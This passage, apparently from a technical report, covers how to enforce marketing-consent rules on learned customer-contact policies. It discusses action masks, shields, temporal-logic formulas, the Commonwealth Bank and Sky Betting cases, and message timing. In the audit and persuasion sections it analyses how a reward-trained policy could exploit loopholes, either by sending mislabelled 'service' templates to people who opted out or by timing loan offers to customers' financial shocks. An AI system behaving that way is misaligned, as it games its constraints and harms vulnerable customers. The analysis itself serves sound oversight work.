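A mask avoids most of these problems because the software carries out an action only if the mask permits it, whatever the network proposes. The proof has to cover only the mask and the few lines of code that apply it. The seven-call mask has 3,432 possible call histories for each debt, so a program can check them all. The proof still holds after the network is retrained. A proof about the network itself would have to be redone for each new version, which would have meant every day for the retrained version of PulseRL.

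The few lines of code that apply the mask need checking too. Software often adds minus infinity to the score of each forbidden action and then picks the action with the highest score. If a fault in the network produces an undefined score ("not a number"), adding minus infinity leaves it undefined, and some standard functions for finding a maximum return the first undefined entry. The system could then pick a forbidden action. Checking the chosen action separately before dispatch would catch this.

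Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the software has verified the action as safe and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. It must also reject any action, such as the mortgage servicer's reminder on Thursday, that can lead to a dead end.

### Shields, and how far experiments on drones carry over

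*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) describes how to generate such a check automatically from a formal rule. The method turns the rule into a small state machine that tracks whether the rule still holds, and combines it with a simplified model of the environment, which lists the events that could follow each action. It then works backwards, much as Rastgoftar did to remove dead ends, and keeps only the actions after which the system can go on obeying the rule, whichever of those events occur.

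Engineers can place the resulting shield before the policy, where it supplies an action mask, or after the policy, where it works as a post-decision filter that changes only unsafe actions. The filter can also accept several actions in order of preference and carry out the first safe one, so nobody has to choose a substitute channel in advance. For example, if the policy ranks a call first, a text second and an email third, and the customer has refused calls, the shield sends the text.

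In the pendulum and drone experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, every method kept the system safe, and replacement performed best. Subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the safety check intervened improved performance further.

The guarantee applies to customer contact better than the ranking does. The guarantee requires a model that covers everything the environment might do. For a drone, this means modelling the physics with bounds on every error. For a consent rule, the model only has to allow for a customer consenting, withdrawing, replying or doing nothing at any moment. It doesn't have to predict whether the customer will pay, because the rule doesn't depend on that. The ranking reflects how particular algorithms learn to control continuous motion by trial and error, whereas most of the contact policies above chose between a few options and learned from old logs. In offline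 training the shield never intervenes on a live action, so the finding about penalties may not apply either.

Data quality is the larger difference. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the system can observe the full state with bounded precision. An engineer can allow for a sensor error of half a degree by keeping the pendulum half a degree further from its limit. A consent record is either right or wrong, so an engineer can't allow for errors in it by adding a margin.

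A company may want to stop before its messages distress someone, without knowing how many messages that takes. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns an unknown safety function while staying within the safety limit at every step. The algorithm needs a starting behaviour already known to be safe, and sending nothing would probably qualify. It also needs information about which states can follow each action, and a safety measurement, which may be noisy, after each step. A system that records clicks and payments but not distress cannot supply that measurement.

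Other systems try to learn the facts that a mask depends on. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the conditions for each action as logic by hand but train a network to judge whether they hold. In one of their tasks, the network has to read a Sudoku grid from an image before the mask can rule out illegal moves. The method learned faster than the alternatives and substantially reduced violations, but it did not eliminate them. If the network misreads the grid, the mask can still allow an illegal move. A company might use such a network to detect hardship in customers' emails, where the alternative is no check at all, but it would be a poor replacement for a consent record.

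### A consent rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, computer scientists at ETH Zürich, have used it with various colleagues to enforce parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, introduce the method with a simple rule, that any use of personal data must follow the user's consent. Adapted to marketing messages, their formula becomes

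```
ALWAYS (FORALL c. marketing(c) IMPLIES ONCE consent(c))
```

The formula requires that, at all times and for every customer `c`, a marketing message is allowed only if `c` has consented at some point. It does not account for withdrawals, so a customer who consented in 2019 and unsubscribed in 2020 still satisfies `ONCE consent(c)` in 2026.

Suppose the company instead wants to encode the rule "no marketing message after a withdrawal unless consent is given again". The logic has an operator for this. `A SINCE B` holds if B happened at some point and A has held at every later point up to now. A literal translation is

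```
ALWAYS (FORALL c. marketing(c) IMPLIES
        NOT ((NOT consent(c)) SINCE withdraw(c)))
```

The last line means that there has been no withdrawal without a later consent. But a customer who has never consented and never withdrawn also passes this test, so the formula would let the company write to strangers. If the law requires consent in the first place, as Australia's does, the rule should be

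```
ALWAYS (FORALL c. marketing(c) IMPLIES
        ((NOT withdraw(c)) SINCE consent(c)))
```

Both versions are valid formulas, and software could enforce either one perfectly. Only someone who knows the law can tell which is right.

To apply the final version, a run-time enforcer needs to store just one yes or no for each customer. Write $w_t$ for permission to send marketing at time $t$, $c_t$ for a consent arriving at that time and $x_t$ for a withdrawal. Then

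$$w_t = c_t \lor (w_{t-1} \land \lnot x_t)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". There are only eight combinations of old permission, consent and withdrawal, so an engineer can check them by hand. Doing so turns up a problem. If a consent and a withdrawal arrive in the same batch, perhaps because two databases synchronise overnight, the formula grants permission. The safer version, $w_t = \lnot x_t \land (c_t \lor w_{t-1})$, lets the withdrawal win.

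The following log shows the enforcer at work for two customers, Ana and Ben:

| Time | Event | Marketing permitted? | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 6 July, 09:00 | Ana consents | Yes | Updates her entry |
| Wed 8 July, 10:00 | The policy proposes a loan offer to Ana | Yes | Lets it through |
| Fri 10 July, 18:20 | Ana unsubscribes | No | Updates her entry |
| Mon 13 July, 10:00 | The policy proposes a loan offer to Ana | No | Blocks it |
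| Mon 13 July, 10:01 | The bank's fraud team sends Ana an alert | No | Lets it through, since the rule covers only marketing |
| Fri 17 July, 14:00 | Ana consents again | Yes | Updates her entry |
| Mon 20 July, 10:00 | The policy proposes a loan offer to Ana | Yes | Lets it through |
| Mon 20 July, 10:00 | The policy proposes a loan offer to Ben, who has never consented | No | Blocks it |

The fraud alert reaches Ana only because its label exempts it. If someone had given the 13 July loan offer the same label, the enforcer would have let it through too.

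The version of the logic that Hublet and colleagues use is called metric because it can also express deadlines, such as "within five days". Some legal deadlines don't fit a fixed number of hours because they exclude weekends and public holidays. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) enforces the country's Spam Act, under which a withdrawal takes effect after five business days, counting the day of the request, according to its *Investigation report* (2023) on Commonwealth Bank. Ana's request of Friday 10 July would therefore take effect at the end of Thursday 16 July, and Monday's offer would have been lawful. To apply this rule, the company would need a calendar program to give the enforcer the end date. Blocking offers immediately is simpler and also satisfies the law.

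### What an enforcer can prevent and what it can only detect

Hublet and colleagues sort events by what the enforcer can do about them. An event is observable if the system reports it to the enforcer. It is suppressable if the enforcer can stop it, because the system asks for permission first. It is causable if the enforcer can bring it about itself, such as deleting a record. An event can belong to more than one group.

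These categories determine which rules software can enforce. If the marketing system requests the enforcer's approval before sending each message, the enforcer can guarantee the consent rule. If an outside agency sends the messages and forwards its delivery log the next morning, the enforcer can only report any breach. The enforcer can guarantee a duty to act only if the required action is a causable event. For example, it can make sure the company deletes a customer's data by a deadline only if the database accepts its delete commands.

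A system that blocked every message would comply with the consent rule but be useless. Hublet and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, transparent enforcement, which requires the enforcer to intervene only when the rule would otherwise be broken. Their tool WhyEnf can identify many formulas that are enforceable, or transparently enforceable, given the categories assigned to each event.

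Enforceability is the only one of their four requirements that a tool can check. Technical experts have to confirm that the system reports its actions and obeys the enforcer's commands. Legal experts have to confirm that the formulas and the definitions of events fit the law, and both groups have to be able to understand the result. Translating law into formulas is easy to get wrong. Hublet and colleagues started from DAPRECO, an existing translation of most of the GDPR into more than 900 formulas, and found inaccuracies in it. No lawyers took part in their case study, so their corrections still need legal review.

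The group has also built working systems. *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023) describes one for web applications that covers consent, the purposes for which a company may use data, and rights such as erasure and objection. The application reports events to an enforcer on a separate platform, where users set their privacy preferences. In three case studies, the researchers found that the system added only modest development work and running time.

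That system builds on a method from *User-Controlled Privacy* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2024), which attaches restrictions to data and follows them through an application. For instance, an email address that a customer gave only for fraud alerts would keep that restriction when a developer copied it into a marketing list. This helps establish that every message passes the check, which is otherwise hard to do in a large company. The method is meant to work even if developers are malicious, and its proofs were checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The guarantee covers only programs that run inside the protected environment, so it cannot stop an employee from typing an address into another program.

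*Making Web Applications GDPR Compliant* compares three such frameworks and reports that each can enforce a different subset of the law's technical requirements if developers configure it correctly, so buying one doesn't by itself ensure compliance.

### What a million clean contacts can establish

Many companies will test their contact systems instead of proving anything about them. Suppose each contact has the same small probability $p$ of breaking a rule, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no breaches in $n$ contacts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

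$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After one million contacts without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is about three per million. A company that sends 100 million messages a year could still commit about 300 breaches in that time. It would need about 300 million test contacts without a breach to bring that figure below one. A single breach in the first million would raise the bound to about 4.7 per million.

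Messages are usually not independent, because a fault in a template appears in every message built on it. A million messages from 200 randomly chosen templates amount to only 200 tests of whether staff prepare templates correctly. The bound is then 3/200, or 1.5% of templates, and a single template can account for millions of messages.

Ordinary traffic also contains few of the difficult cases. If one contact in 10,000 involves someone who opted out in the past hour, a million contacts include only about 100 such cases. Even if a test on those contacts finds no violations, the failure rate could still be 3% in the situation the rule is meant for. Engineers should therefore construct boundary cases. For the consent rule, they could test a message proposed one second before and one second after a withdrawal, two customers who share an email address, a customer who opts out by text and then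 receives an email, and a withdrawal that arrives while the database is down.

They can also generate millions of artificial histories and run each through two versions of the rule, the fast one in the live system and a slow, simple one written by someone else. Any disagreement exposes a programming error. The test won't catch a mistake if both programmers misread the law in the same way, because the two versions will agree.

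In a replay test, the company runs past decisions through the current mask to find messages that the mask would now block. The test must use the records as they stood at the time of each decision, which New York's dated taxpayer histories would have allowed. With today's records, a customer who consented last week will appear to have consented last year.

Training can also lead a learned policy to contact more of the customers the mask handles wrongly. Suppose the mask overlooks opt-outs by customers with two accounts, and these customers receive 1% of messages during testing. If they respond well to offers, the retrained policy may increase their share to 10%. The number of breaches would then rise about tenfold, with no change to the mask. A proof about the mask would still be valid after retraining, but the company would have to repeat its statistical tests.

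An audit should therefore look for changes in whom the policy contacts and how. If the number of blocked proposals drops to zero, the policy may have learned the rule, or the check may have stopped running. To find out which, the company can keep a few dummy customers who have withdrawn consent and propose a message to each of them every day. Auditors should also count the exempt messages that customers receive before and after they opt out. If the policy can choose between templates, and some promotional ones are labelled "service", it has an incentive to send those to people who have refused marketing.

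### Commonwealth Bank's unsubscribe links and labels

ACMA has penalised Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, twice for breaking the rules on consent and unsubscribing. The first investigation began in October 2022 after customers complained. The bank paid A$3.55 million, a record at the time, according to ACMA's *Commonwealth Bank penalised $3.55 million for spam breaches* (2023). ACMA had warned the bank early on about a possible problem, but the steps the bank took did not work.

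The second investigation covered messages from November 2022 to April 2024, and ACMA's *Investigation report* (2024) gives much larger numbers. They are upper limits, because neither side could verify exact counts at that scale. The table combines both reports. The last column is an inference, since ACMA did not sort the causes in this way:

| Breach | Messages | Cause that the bank gave | Claim that failed |
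|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing more than five business days after an attempt to unsubscribe, 2022 | 5,949 | The unsubscribe link did not work | The data are true |
| Unsubscribe link that did not work, 2021–22 | 4,015,407 | Human error or oversight | The data are true |
| Customers had to log in to unsubscribe, 2021–22 | 61,773,542 | Human error or oversight | The formal rule matches the law |
| No working way to unsubscribe, 2022–24 | Up to 170,678,086 | Staff or systems classed marketing as "service non-commercial" or "compliance" messages | The data are true, or the formal rule matches the law |
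| No consent, or consent withdrawn, 2022–24 | Up to 34,859,742 | The same misclassification | The same |

The last two rows overlap, because the messages without consent also lacked a way to unsubscribe.

The bank could have misclassified messages because someone mislabelled the templates under a correct definition of marketing, which would make the data false, or because its definition left out something that the law includes, which would make the rule wrong. ACMA examined 955 templates and found most of them commercial, some because of their own text and others because of what a link or phone number led to. A definition that covered only the text of the message would have missed the second group. Some of the messages told customers that they could not unsubscribe.

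Neither report mentions a learned policy as a cause. ACMA's *Enforceable Undertaking* (2023), a set of commitments the bank made after the first investigation, names the Customer Engagement Engine as the bank's main system for commercial messages but does not attribute the breaches to it. The reports also contain no sign that messages bypassed a check or that anything changed between the check and dispatch.

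A verified enforcer would probably have let most of these messages through. Because the link was broken, the bank's records didn't show that a customer had tried to unsubscribe, so an enforcer using those records would have treated her consent as still valid. A replay test on the same records would have passed too. An employee could have found the fault by clicking the link in an email sent to a test address and checking whether the emails stopped. The bank was later able to identify people who had clicked, since it counted the messages they received afterwards, so a daily comparison of clicks with recorded withdrawals might have exposed the gap within days.

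Automated tests would also have missed the mislabelled templates. If the label exempts a message from the consent rule, a program can check all 170 million messages and report no breaches, so people have to read some of them. If 1% of the messages labelled as service were promotional, a random sample of 300 emails, which takes a day or two to read, would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

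An automatic classifier could help with the reading, but it will make mistakes, as the learned masks of Han and colleagues did. A bank could limit the damage by letting the classifier move a template from service to marketing on its own, since the consent rule applies to marketing, and requiring a person to approve any move from marketing to service.

The penalty for the second round was A$7,502,610. ACMA's *Infringement Notice* (2024) calculates it from a small selection of the breaches, with no more than 50 of each type per day. It counts 600 messages without consent at A$6,260 each and 1,197 without a way to unsubscribe at A$3,130 each. The penalty averages about 4.4 cents for each of the 170 million messages. The selected breaches all date from between August and December 2023, after the bank had given its first undertaking.

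If a company treated that 4.4 cents as the price of a breach in its reward function, a policy would send any unlawful message worth more than that. A court could have imposed a much larger penalty, up to A$626,000 a day for a company without a prior record and A$3.13 million a day for one with a record, according to ACMA's *Commonwealth Bank pays $7.5m for more spam breaches* (2024). But even a large fine is small per message if the company sends enough messages, which is a good reason to keep these rules in the mask.

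The bank gave a second, broader undertaking for three years, promising to carry out an independent consultant's recommendations on its procedures, training and systems (Commonwealth Bank, 2024). ACMA's *Regulatory guide No. 1* lists the undertaking under August 2024, so it should run until August 2027.

Other companies have since made similar mistakes. ACMA's *Latitude Finance pays $3.96m for more spam breaches* reports the lender's second penalty, after it sent more than 2.3 million marketing messages without accurate contact information between March 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 344,416 also lacked a working way to unsubscribe.

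In November 2026, ACMA announced a penalty of A$653,400 against SpinTel, a telecoms company that had sent offers to former customers, some of whom had left up to 13 years earlier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Legal Limits Of ‘winback’ Or ‘reactivation’ Marketing* (2026) explains that SpinTel had inferred consent from their past custom and from a contract clause about a "continuing business relationship". ACMA considered cancelling a service a clear sign that the customer no longer expected marketing.

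In a formal rule, cancellation must therefore end inferred consent. ACMA did not specify whether consent ends when the customer gives notice, when the service stops or at some later date. A company that wants a hard constraint can use the date of notice, which is the earliest of the three. The enforcer would then need cancellation events as well as unsubscribe requests. If the billing system holds those events but the marketing system never receives them, the company will keep writing to people who have cancelled.

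## A gambling customer's case against Sky Betting: when recorded consent was not enough

Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), a British online betting company, had recorded that a customer opted in to marketing, whereas Commonwealth Bank's records wrongly listed people as willing to receive it. The courts had to decide whether the SBG customer's choice counted as consent when a gambling problem had contributed to it. In January 2025 the High Court held that it did not. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026, and the customer has since been given permission to appeal further on at least part of his case.

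### What the customer clicked

The courts call the customer RTM to protect his identity. He had overcome his gambling problem by early 2019, and he sued over the two years before that. He claimed that SBG had used his data to target him with marketing, and that this made him gamble and lose more. Lord Justice Warby (2026), in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, the lead judgment on appeal, sets out what SBG recorded:

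| Date | SBG's account of events | RTM's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | He opened an account and clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. SBG sent him no direct marketing. | He did not open the cookie policy |
| 26 July 2017 | He changed his marketing preferences to opt in | He did not recall opting in |
| 28 July 2017 | SBG began sending him direct marketing | He believed he had set marketing to "off" |
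| April 2018 | He scrolled through new terms and a new privacy notice, ticked two boxes after each, and chose to keep his current marketing preferences | He read none of it, and would have ticked the boxes to make it go away |

British law requires consent for marketing emails and for most cookies, the small files that a website stores on a visitor's device. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove it.

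RTM argued that he had never opted in, not that his addiction cancelled a choice he had made. The trial judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, arrived at the second argument herself, and the Court of Appeal later held that she had not given SBG a fair chance to answer it.

### High value, but never high risk

SBG kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, which quotes the trial judgment at length. Its marketing team used propensity models, which estimate how likely a customer is to respond, and fed the responses back into later campaigns. The models identified RTM as a "high-value" customer. SBG had rules that suppressed marketing to customers at risk, but RTM never triggered them. The judge found that the financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

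A model can produce this ranking from customers' bets and responses alone, without any information about addiction. Suppose one customer bets on weekend football and loses £20 a month. A free-bet offer raises his betting by 5%, which is worth about £1 a month in extra losses. Another customer bets most days, loses £900 a month and opens nearly every email. The same offer raises his betting by 20%, which is worth £180 a month. A system that ranks customers by the money an offer brings in will put the second man far ahead.

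The second man might be wealthy and enjoying himself, or he might earn £1,500 a month and be unable to stop. If the model has no data on income, it cannot distinguish the two cases. A suppression rule that starts at losses of £3,000 a month applies the same threshold in both, although he could reach it only if he were wealthy.

The ranking can still concentrate people with gambling problems at the top. Suppose 2% of customers have a problem, and 60% of those fall in the top tenth by predicted value. That group is 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% of all customers and 12% of the top tenth, which is six times the 2% rate across all customers. A high ranking does not establish that a customer has a problem, since most high-value customers in this example do not, but it is a good reason to check before sending another offer. SBG's own witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be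 among those most at risk.

Predicted value can also mislead a company about someone who stops gambling. Entain's *Global CLV Dynamics* (2024), a project outline from the group that owns Ladbrokes and Coral, describes predicted lifetime value as a guide to marketing and retention. Such a model will tend to treat a pause as lost revenue. The gap in the betting record may look the same whether a customer has moved to a competitor or is trying to quit, so an offer meant to win back a competitor's customer could reach someone trying to quit and undo their efforts. When RTM stopped using the platform, Sky Betting was keen to "win back" his custom, according to trial documents reported by The Guardian.

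Removing cookies would not have solved this. The Court of Appeal found no evidence that SBG had used cookie data for the emails, calls and offers RTM complained about. SBG had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, which any betting company has to record.

The published record also does not show that SBG used reinforcement learning. A propensity model predicts a customer's response, and staff or fixed rules can then determine whom to contact. A contact policy trained on betting revenue could learn from the same transactions, and its reward would also include revenue from later bets, so it would be rewarded at least as much for favouring customers like RTM.

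### Which limits would have blocked a message

The usual hard constraints on a contact policy would have had quite different effects on RTM's messages:

| Limit | Effect in RTM's case |
|---|---|
| Consent flag | Would have blocked marketing before his opt-in on 26 July 2017 and allowed it afterwards |
| Frequency cap | Could have blocked many messages, depending on the number chosen |
| Quiet hours | Unknown, because the appeal judgment does not give sending times |
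| Self-exclusion list | Would have blocked messages only if he had asked SBG to bar him from gambling; the appeal judgment mentions no such request |
| SBG's financial risk triggers | Blocked nothing, because he never reached them |

RTM claimed that he received an average of two marketing emails a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). If so, a cap of one a day would have stopped at least half of them, and a cap of two a week at least twelve in every fourteen. A frequency cap is the only standard limit in the table that would clearly have reduced his marketing after he opted in. But a policy limited to two emails a week would send the two with the highest expected return, so the effect on his gambling could have fallen by much less than the number of emails.

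Quiet hours would have helped only if SBG sent messages at night. RTM's lawyer said SBG's data points included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*. If someone usually starts gambling at eight in the evening, an offer at seven can reach them shortly before they start and still be within permitted hours.

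A self-exclusion list depends on the customer recognising the problem and signing up, and on the company applying the list to every message. In a case separate from RTM's, Britain's Gambling Commission found that one of the companies behind SBG had broken the rule on keeping marketing from self-excluded customers (*Sanction for Bonne Terre Limited*, 2022).

SBG's risk triggers were the safeguard meant for someone in his position. The company also used models to look for problem gambling. DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers*, an undated trade article, describes suppressed marketing, deposit limits and personal calls for customers the models flagged. Blocking offers to every flagged customer does not protect someone the models miss. Rules that compare a customer's activity with his own past, such as a sudden doubling of deposits, might catch people whose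 losses are small in absolute terms. They would also flag some people who had just received a bonus at work, but those mistaken flags would lose the company some sales and do the customers little harm.

### Why the High Court rejected his consent

The consent flag allowed nearly all the disputed messages, so the deciding question was whether the consent it recorded was valid. Collins Rice considered what RTM had actually understood and wanted, whether he had chosen autonomously, and how good SBG's evidence of that choice was.

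She thought a person could give valid consent without reading the privacy notice if he had freely chosen not to read it. She also thought SBG's April 2018 process was good enough that a customer who ticked the boxes had probably made a real choice. But that probability for customers in general did not decide RTM's case. She accepted his evidence that gambling had compromised his decisions, and concluded, on what she called a fine balance, that his consent was not free enough.

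For a contact system, her test amounts to

```
valid_consent = ticked_box AND good_information AND autonomous_choice
```

The company can record the first two terms, but the third depends on the customer's state of mind. A mask could therefore apply the rule correctly, using accurate records of every click, and still permit an unlawful message. Collins Rice accepted that even the best process would leave a small risk of this, and held that the company had to bear it. SBC News (2025) reported that she confined her decision to the facts and period before her.

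### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

The Court of Appeal held that the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was free, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in his mind, and his vulnerability is irrelevant to whether he consented.

Warby's first reason was that the law defines consent as an "indication" of someone's wishes, and an indication is an act. Whether it is specific or unambiguous depends on the act itself, and whether it is informed depends on what the company told the customer. He saw no reason to treat "freely given" differently.

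He found the same approach in decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. In Planet49, a lottery website used a pre-ticked box, and the court held that leaving it ticked was not consent because the user had done nothing. In Orange Romania, customers had to complete an extra form to refuse storage of their identity documents, which interfered with their freedom to object. Both cases concerned how the company had asked for consent, and the court did not have to examine what a particular customer was thinking.

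Under the High Court's test, no company could design a process that was sure to comply. Alcohol sellers would face the same problem as gambling companies, as would any business whose customer was secretly being blackmailed. Warby also objected that the trial judge had measured the "quality" of consent on a scale with no clear units or threshold. The law normally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, even irrational ones.

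Some of the official guidance is closer to RTM's position. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together EU regulators, advises that consent is not free where there is an "inability to exercise free will". Taken alone, that phrase could describe compulsive gambling. Warby accepted that some passages were consistent with a subjective element, but took the guidance as a whole to be about the relationship between the company and its customers.

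SBG and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had proposed a compromise in which an addiction could count if the company knew or should have known about it. The court rejected this as a test of consent. The test would have required judges to examine both the customer's and the company's state of mind.

But Warby suggested two other ways to protect vulnerable customers. If a customer tells the company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose, ticking a box might not count as unambiguous consent. And using his data might be unfair, even with consent, if the company knew or should have known that something had overborne his will. These remarks do not bind later courts, though Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) advised organisations to watch the line of argument the remarks may have opened.

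The second suggestion would matter a great deal for contact systems, because "should have known" would direct attention to the data a company already holds. A detailed profile that helped select the customer for an offer could then become evidence that the company should have noticed his problem.

### What is settled and what is not

As of 4 December 2026, lower courts in England and Wales must apply the objective test. On 28 September, the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on part of his case. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues, one on whether consent has subjective elements and two on procedure, but does not identify which of them the permission covers. It is therefore uncertain whether the Supreme Court will reconsider the objective test.

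The Court of Appeal's decision did not establish that SBG had acted lawfully throughout. SBG accepted that its early method of obtaining consent to cookies was inadequate. The court left open, pending further argument, whether RTM's July 2017 opt-in met all four legal criteria and whether the trial judge had in effect approved the 2018 process. RTM's claims that SBG used his data unfairly also remain, but they concern the content of the privacy notices. He had not argued that SBG should have recognised his addiction.

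SBG has a strong argument about consent. It had a record of the customer's choice and could not observe his state of mind, and the trial judge accepted that he had wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. The argument is weaker as a defence of the suppression triggers, because SBG chose those thresholds and held a detailed record of his gambling. It is harder to say how much SBG should have inferred from that record. Betting transactions show how much someone spends but not necessarily how much he earns, and the trial judge made no finding that SBG had grounds to know the customer was a problem gambler.

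SBG disputed the High Court's ruling and said it had significantly changed its controls over the previous six years, according to Bailiwick Express' *Gambling company breached rules with parasitic email targeting*. The court's account of SBG's suppression rules may therefore be out of date.

No court has found that the marketing caused RTM's losses. The High Court left compensation for a later hearing, and 5 Essex Chambers' *Consent, gambling addiction, and the importance of the individual facts* (2025) warned that causation could prevent him from recovering substantial sums even if he won on consent. He might have placed many of the same bets without the emails. His responsiveness to marketing does not prove otherwise, because someone who gambles every day will often gamble shortly after receiving an email.

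### Whether contact changes gambling

A comparison with customers who receive no message can separate these explanations. SBG's online casino, Sky Vegas, made such a comparison. Its system identified players on an unusually unlucky run, excluded those classed as at risk, and credited a bonus and sent a message within two seconds of a game result. Over two months, the bonus considerably reduced the share of players who had stopped playing one, seven and fourteen days later, according to DataIQ's *Data-Driven Brand Marketer*.

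This is some evidence that a well-timed offer can keep people gambling, but the article does not give the size of the effect or explain how the company selected the control group. The test also combined a message with free credit, so it cannot isolate the effect of the message. It measured whether players stayed active, not how much they lost. If a player was trying to stop, the company would have counted a relapse as a success. Nothing links this system to RTM.

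A randomised trial in Australia, published in 2025, tested the effect of contact more directly by assigning some bettors to opt out of betting companies' direct marketing. They placed fewer bets, spent less and reported fewer short-term harms than bettors who kept receiving it. Random assignment makes it much less likely that the difference arose because keener gamblers attract more marketing. But participants knew whether they had opted out, and opting out may itself have prompted some to cut back. It was also too short to show whether the benefit lasts. The trial supports RTM's general claim that marketing can increase gambling, but it cannot show how much of his loss the emails caused.

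### The British marketing rules since May 2025

Since 1 May 2025, the Gambling Commission has required online operators to let customers choose marketing separately for each type of product, such as betting or casino games, and for each channel, such as email or text. Every option must default to no marketing. A contact system therefore has to record consent for each combination of product and channel, instead of using a single flag. If a customer has agreed only to emails about football betting, the mask must block texts about football betting and emails about slot machines.

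The grid would have given RTM more chances to refuse than the 2018 screen, which let him keep his existing preferences with one choice. It also stops a policy from using an interest in one product as permission to promote another. But someone who ticks every box because he craves the offers will still receive them. The grid also does not limit how many emails the company sends him about football, or stop it from ranking him first because he loses the most.

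Another Commission rule addresses that problem more directly by requiring operators to stop marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm. But operators define those indicators in their own procedures, so the rule protects a customer like RTM only if the company sets thresholds low enough for his behaviour to meet them.

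## Experiments on optimised persuasion: what a policy learns within its limits

Even under a cap of two emails a week, Sky Betting could have sent them on the evenings when a customer was most likely to bet. If people respond most readily on their worst days, a policy trained on responses will tend to send its messages on those days. Experiments on persuasion support parts of this account, but few test timing.

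### One message a week and a bad day

Suppose a lender may send each customer one loan offer per week, counted from Monday to Sunday. Customers accept 2% of offers on an ordinary day and 8% on the evening of a financial shock, such as a car repair that empties their account. One customer has an ordinary week, and the policy sends her offer on Sunday. Another pays for a repair on Wednesday, and the policy sends her offer that evening. Both customers have consented and both offers arrive within permitted hours, so the action mask blocks neither.

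The policy holds back because waiting costs it nothing until Sunday. Let $p$ be the chance of a shock on any given day. On a Saturday without a shock, sending the offer brings 0.02 expected responses. Holding it until Sunday brings

$$0.08\,p + 0.02\,(1-p) = 0.02 + 0.06\,p$$

which is larger whenever shocks are possible at all. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. If $p$ is 5%, about 30% of customers have a shock during the week, and the average response rate is 0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 2% = 3.8%. Sending on a fixed day would achieve 2.3%, so waiting brings in about two-thirds more responses from the same number of messages.

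Even if the state has no entry called "financial shock", a low balance, a declined card payment or a burst of log-ins to the banking app can carry the same information, and the policy will learn to use whichever of them tends to precede a response.

Under a sliding window, sending a message late also delays the next one. If the lender may send one message in any seven consecutive days, sending at every opportunity brings $(0.02+0.06p)/7$ responses a day. Waiting for a shock each time brings $0.08/(6+1/p)$, because the cap blocks six days after each message and the next shock then takes $1/p$ days on average to arrive. Waiting is better only if shocks come more often than about once in 18 days. A customer who has a shock once a month would therefore get an offer every week, while one who has a shock every ten days would get offers only when she has a shock. The stricter cap protects people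 with fairly stable finances from this timing, but not those whose finances are least stable.

### When the timing helps and when it harms

People may respond more often after a shock because they need the offer more or because they judge it less carefully. Offering a customer a loan at that time is harmful if the loan costs more than the alternatives she would have found the next day, stress stops her from comparing them, and she cannot easily reverse the decision. A message sent at that time is helpful if it offers something the shock makes more valuable, such as a payment holiday, and she would still be glad of it a month later.

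For example, suppose a payment holiday saves each customer who accepts it £30 in fees, while an expensive loan leaves each borrower £50 worse off than waiting would have. Suppose also that when the lender messages 100 customers on the evening after a shock, eight accept whichever product it offers. The payment holiday leaves those eight £240 better off in total and the loan leaves them £400 worse off, but a policy rewarded for responses receives the same reward for both.

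The word "nudge" does not settle which of these is acceptable. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, used it for any feature of how or when a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing their financial incentives. By that definition, the timing of both messages is a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein thought a good nudge should leave people better off by their own judgement, but their definition does not require it.

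Definitions of manipulation differ over what makes an influence wrong. Some philosophers say the influence must be hidden. The loan offer would probably qualify, since the customer does not know why it arrived on Wednesday, but so would a payment holiday offered for the same undisclosed reason. Others say the influence must bypass someone's reasoning or exploit weaknesses in it, so the answer depends on whether the repair clouded the customer's judgement or only changed her needs. If manipulation requires intent, the lender might be innocent at first, because nobody planned the pattern, but not after its staff had noticed the pattern and left it running. On another view, an influence is manipulative if the influencer does not care whether the other person decides well. A policy trained only on responses meets that definition even when its messages happen to help, because its training takes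 no account of how well customers decide.

### A chatbot that singled out 2% of its users

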